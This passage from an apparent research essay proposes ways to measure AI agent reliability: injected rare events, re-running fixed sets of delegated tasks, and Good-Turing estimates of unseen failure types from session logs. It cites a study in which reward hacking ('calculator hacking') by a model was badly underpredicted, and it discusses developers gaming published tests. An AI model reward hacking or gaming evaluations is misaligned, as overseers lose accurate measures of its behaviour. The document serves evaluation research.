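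The agent would then do the same tasks with a rare event, with a common event or with neither, in random order. If it did worse with rare events than with common ones of equal difficulty, rarity would be the likely cause. Detecting a drop from 95% success to 85% takes about 140 runs in each group. Repeating the test with later models, using new events each time, would show whether the effect of rarity was shrinking.

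Rabanser and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They made tools fail 20% of the time, for example by timing out, and most models performed almost as well as usual. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt some models more than the faults did. This is slight evidence that rarity isn't the main problem, since people reword requests all the time. But developers know about timeouts and can train for them, so the experiment doesn't show how agents handle events nobody expected.

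### Re-running the same delegated work

If OpenAI measured completion rates on a fixed set of tasks, changes in what its researchers delegate would no longer affect those rates. The company would draw about 400 past requests at random and save the files, tools and documents available at the time. Reviewers would remove impossible requests and write down what counts as success. Every new model would attempt these tasks, and reviewers would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. A set of 400 tasks would usually be enough to distinguish a 49% completion rate from a 59% one. A fresh sample each year would show how much the researchers' requests had changed.

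OpenAI has used a similar method to predict misbehavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehavior in these replies with the rate after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, for a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking, was 21 times too low.

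Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Reproducing the original tools and files is therefore especially important when re-running delegated work. The main study excluded business customers and Codex. It also measured single replies, so it doesn't show whether agents completed long projects.

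### Logging types of failure

A log of failures can be used to estimate how often an agent will fail in a way nobody has yet recorded. The method, called the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of failure types that appear exactly once by the number of sessions in the log. If the sessions are shuffled, the failure in the last one is new to the log only if no other session contains the same type, and the chance of this equals that fraction. The same fraction is the estimate for the next session. *Forking* (2026) notes that the underlying equation holds on average, so the estimate from any single log can be off.

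Suppose a company logs 1,000 one-hour sessions, with at most one failure in each (the counts are invented):

| Times a type appeared | Types | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 30 | 30 |
| Twice | 12 | 24 |
| 3 to 10 times | 14 | 70 |
| More than 10 times | 4 | 76 |
| Total | 60 | 200 |

The chance that the next session contains a new type of failure is about 30/1,000, or 3%. The agent fails in 20% of sessions, so about 15% of its failures are new. If developers fixed all 60 known types and nothing else, the agent would still fail in about 3% of sessions. Its 50% horizon would grow from 3 hours to 23, assuming the chance of failure per hour stays constant throughout a task.

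A year later, the company repeats the exercise with the best new model. If new types became rarer at the pace of the current trend, about three types would appear only once. With a 14-month doubling time there would be about 17, and with no progress there would still be 30. Chance could move a count of 30 up or down by about 11, so 1,000 sessions are enough to tell 3 from 30 but not to reliably tell 17 from 30. Five logs of 1,000 sessions each would be enough for that. The logs being compared must be equally long, because a longer log leaves fewer types undiscovered even if the agent hasn't improved.

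*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 5,001 coding-agent sessions from public software projects. A language model described the failures, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 types. In simulations that drew sessions at random, the chance of seeing a new type fell slowly from about 15% to below 10%. When it reached 10%, about two thirds of failures were still of new types.

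This is some of the most direct evidence of a long tail in agents' work, but it depends on how finely the researchers divided the failures. A 15% failure rate implies about 750 failures, or 1.4 per type. With broader types, fewer failures would look new. The data cover only one period, so they don't show whether newer models have a shorter tail.

A developer who checks the estimate repeatedly and stops when it looks low tends to stop too early. Li and colleagues derived an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. Using this limit, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. When a language model did most of the labeling, the test needed 8,943 sessions, but people had to check only 896 of them.

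The log also needs to record where each failure began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model apply a written protocol to 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence of the error before the final failure, but they rarely acted on it. A separate text search found that 26 of 58 runs in one collection had ended after a content filter crashed the system. The existing labels attributed most of these failures to an agent, so a log based on them would have recorded a software fault as a lack of ability.

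The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Companies therefore need to log how serious each failure was as well as its type. Even then, they can't use the logs to rule out disasters too rare to have appeared in them.

### Who could run the tests

METR or a university group could cut tasks at several lengths and insert rare events, but this would take substantial computing and staff time. Testing 50 projects at four lengths with 40 runs each would take 8,000 runs per model, compared with the roughly 1,000 METR does now.

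Developers and large employers are best placed to re-run delegated work and log failures, because they have the requests and files. Banks could be among the first employers to do this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that test reports include repeated runs, controlled changes to tasks, and recurring failures. Outside researchers can use public chats, which Williams and colleagues found gave weaker but still useful predictions, or Li and colleagues' public coding sessions. But people who publish their sessions may do different work from people inside a company.

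Publishing test tasks lets developers train on them, which matters most when the test has few tasks. METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours in 2025, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Kwa says developers can train on any task that can be scored automatically. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, test designers would have to make their tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on.

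Keeping the tasks private avoids this problem but makes the results harder to check. A developer whose agents had stopped improving at real work would also have little reason to say so. Developers could publish the number of sessions, the number of failures and the number of failure types seen only once, which would reveal a lot without releasing code or customer data. They could still make the last number look better by defining failure types broadly, so an outside auditor should set the definitions before counting starts.
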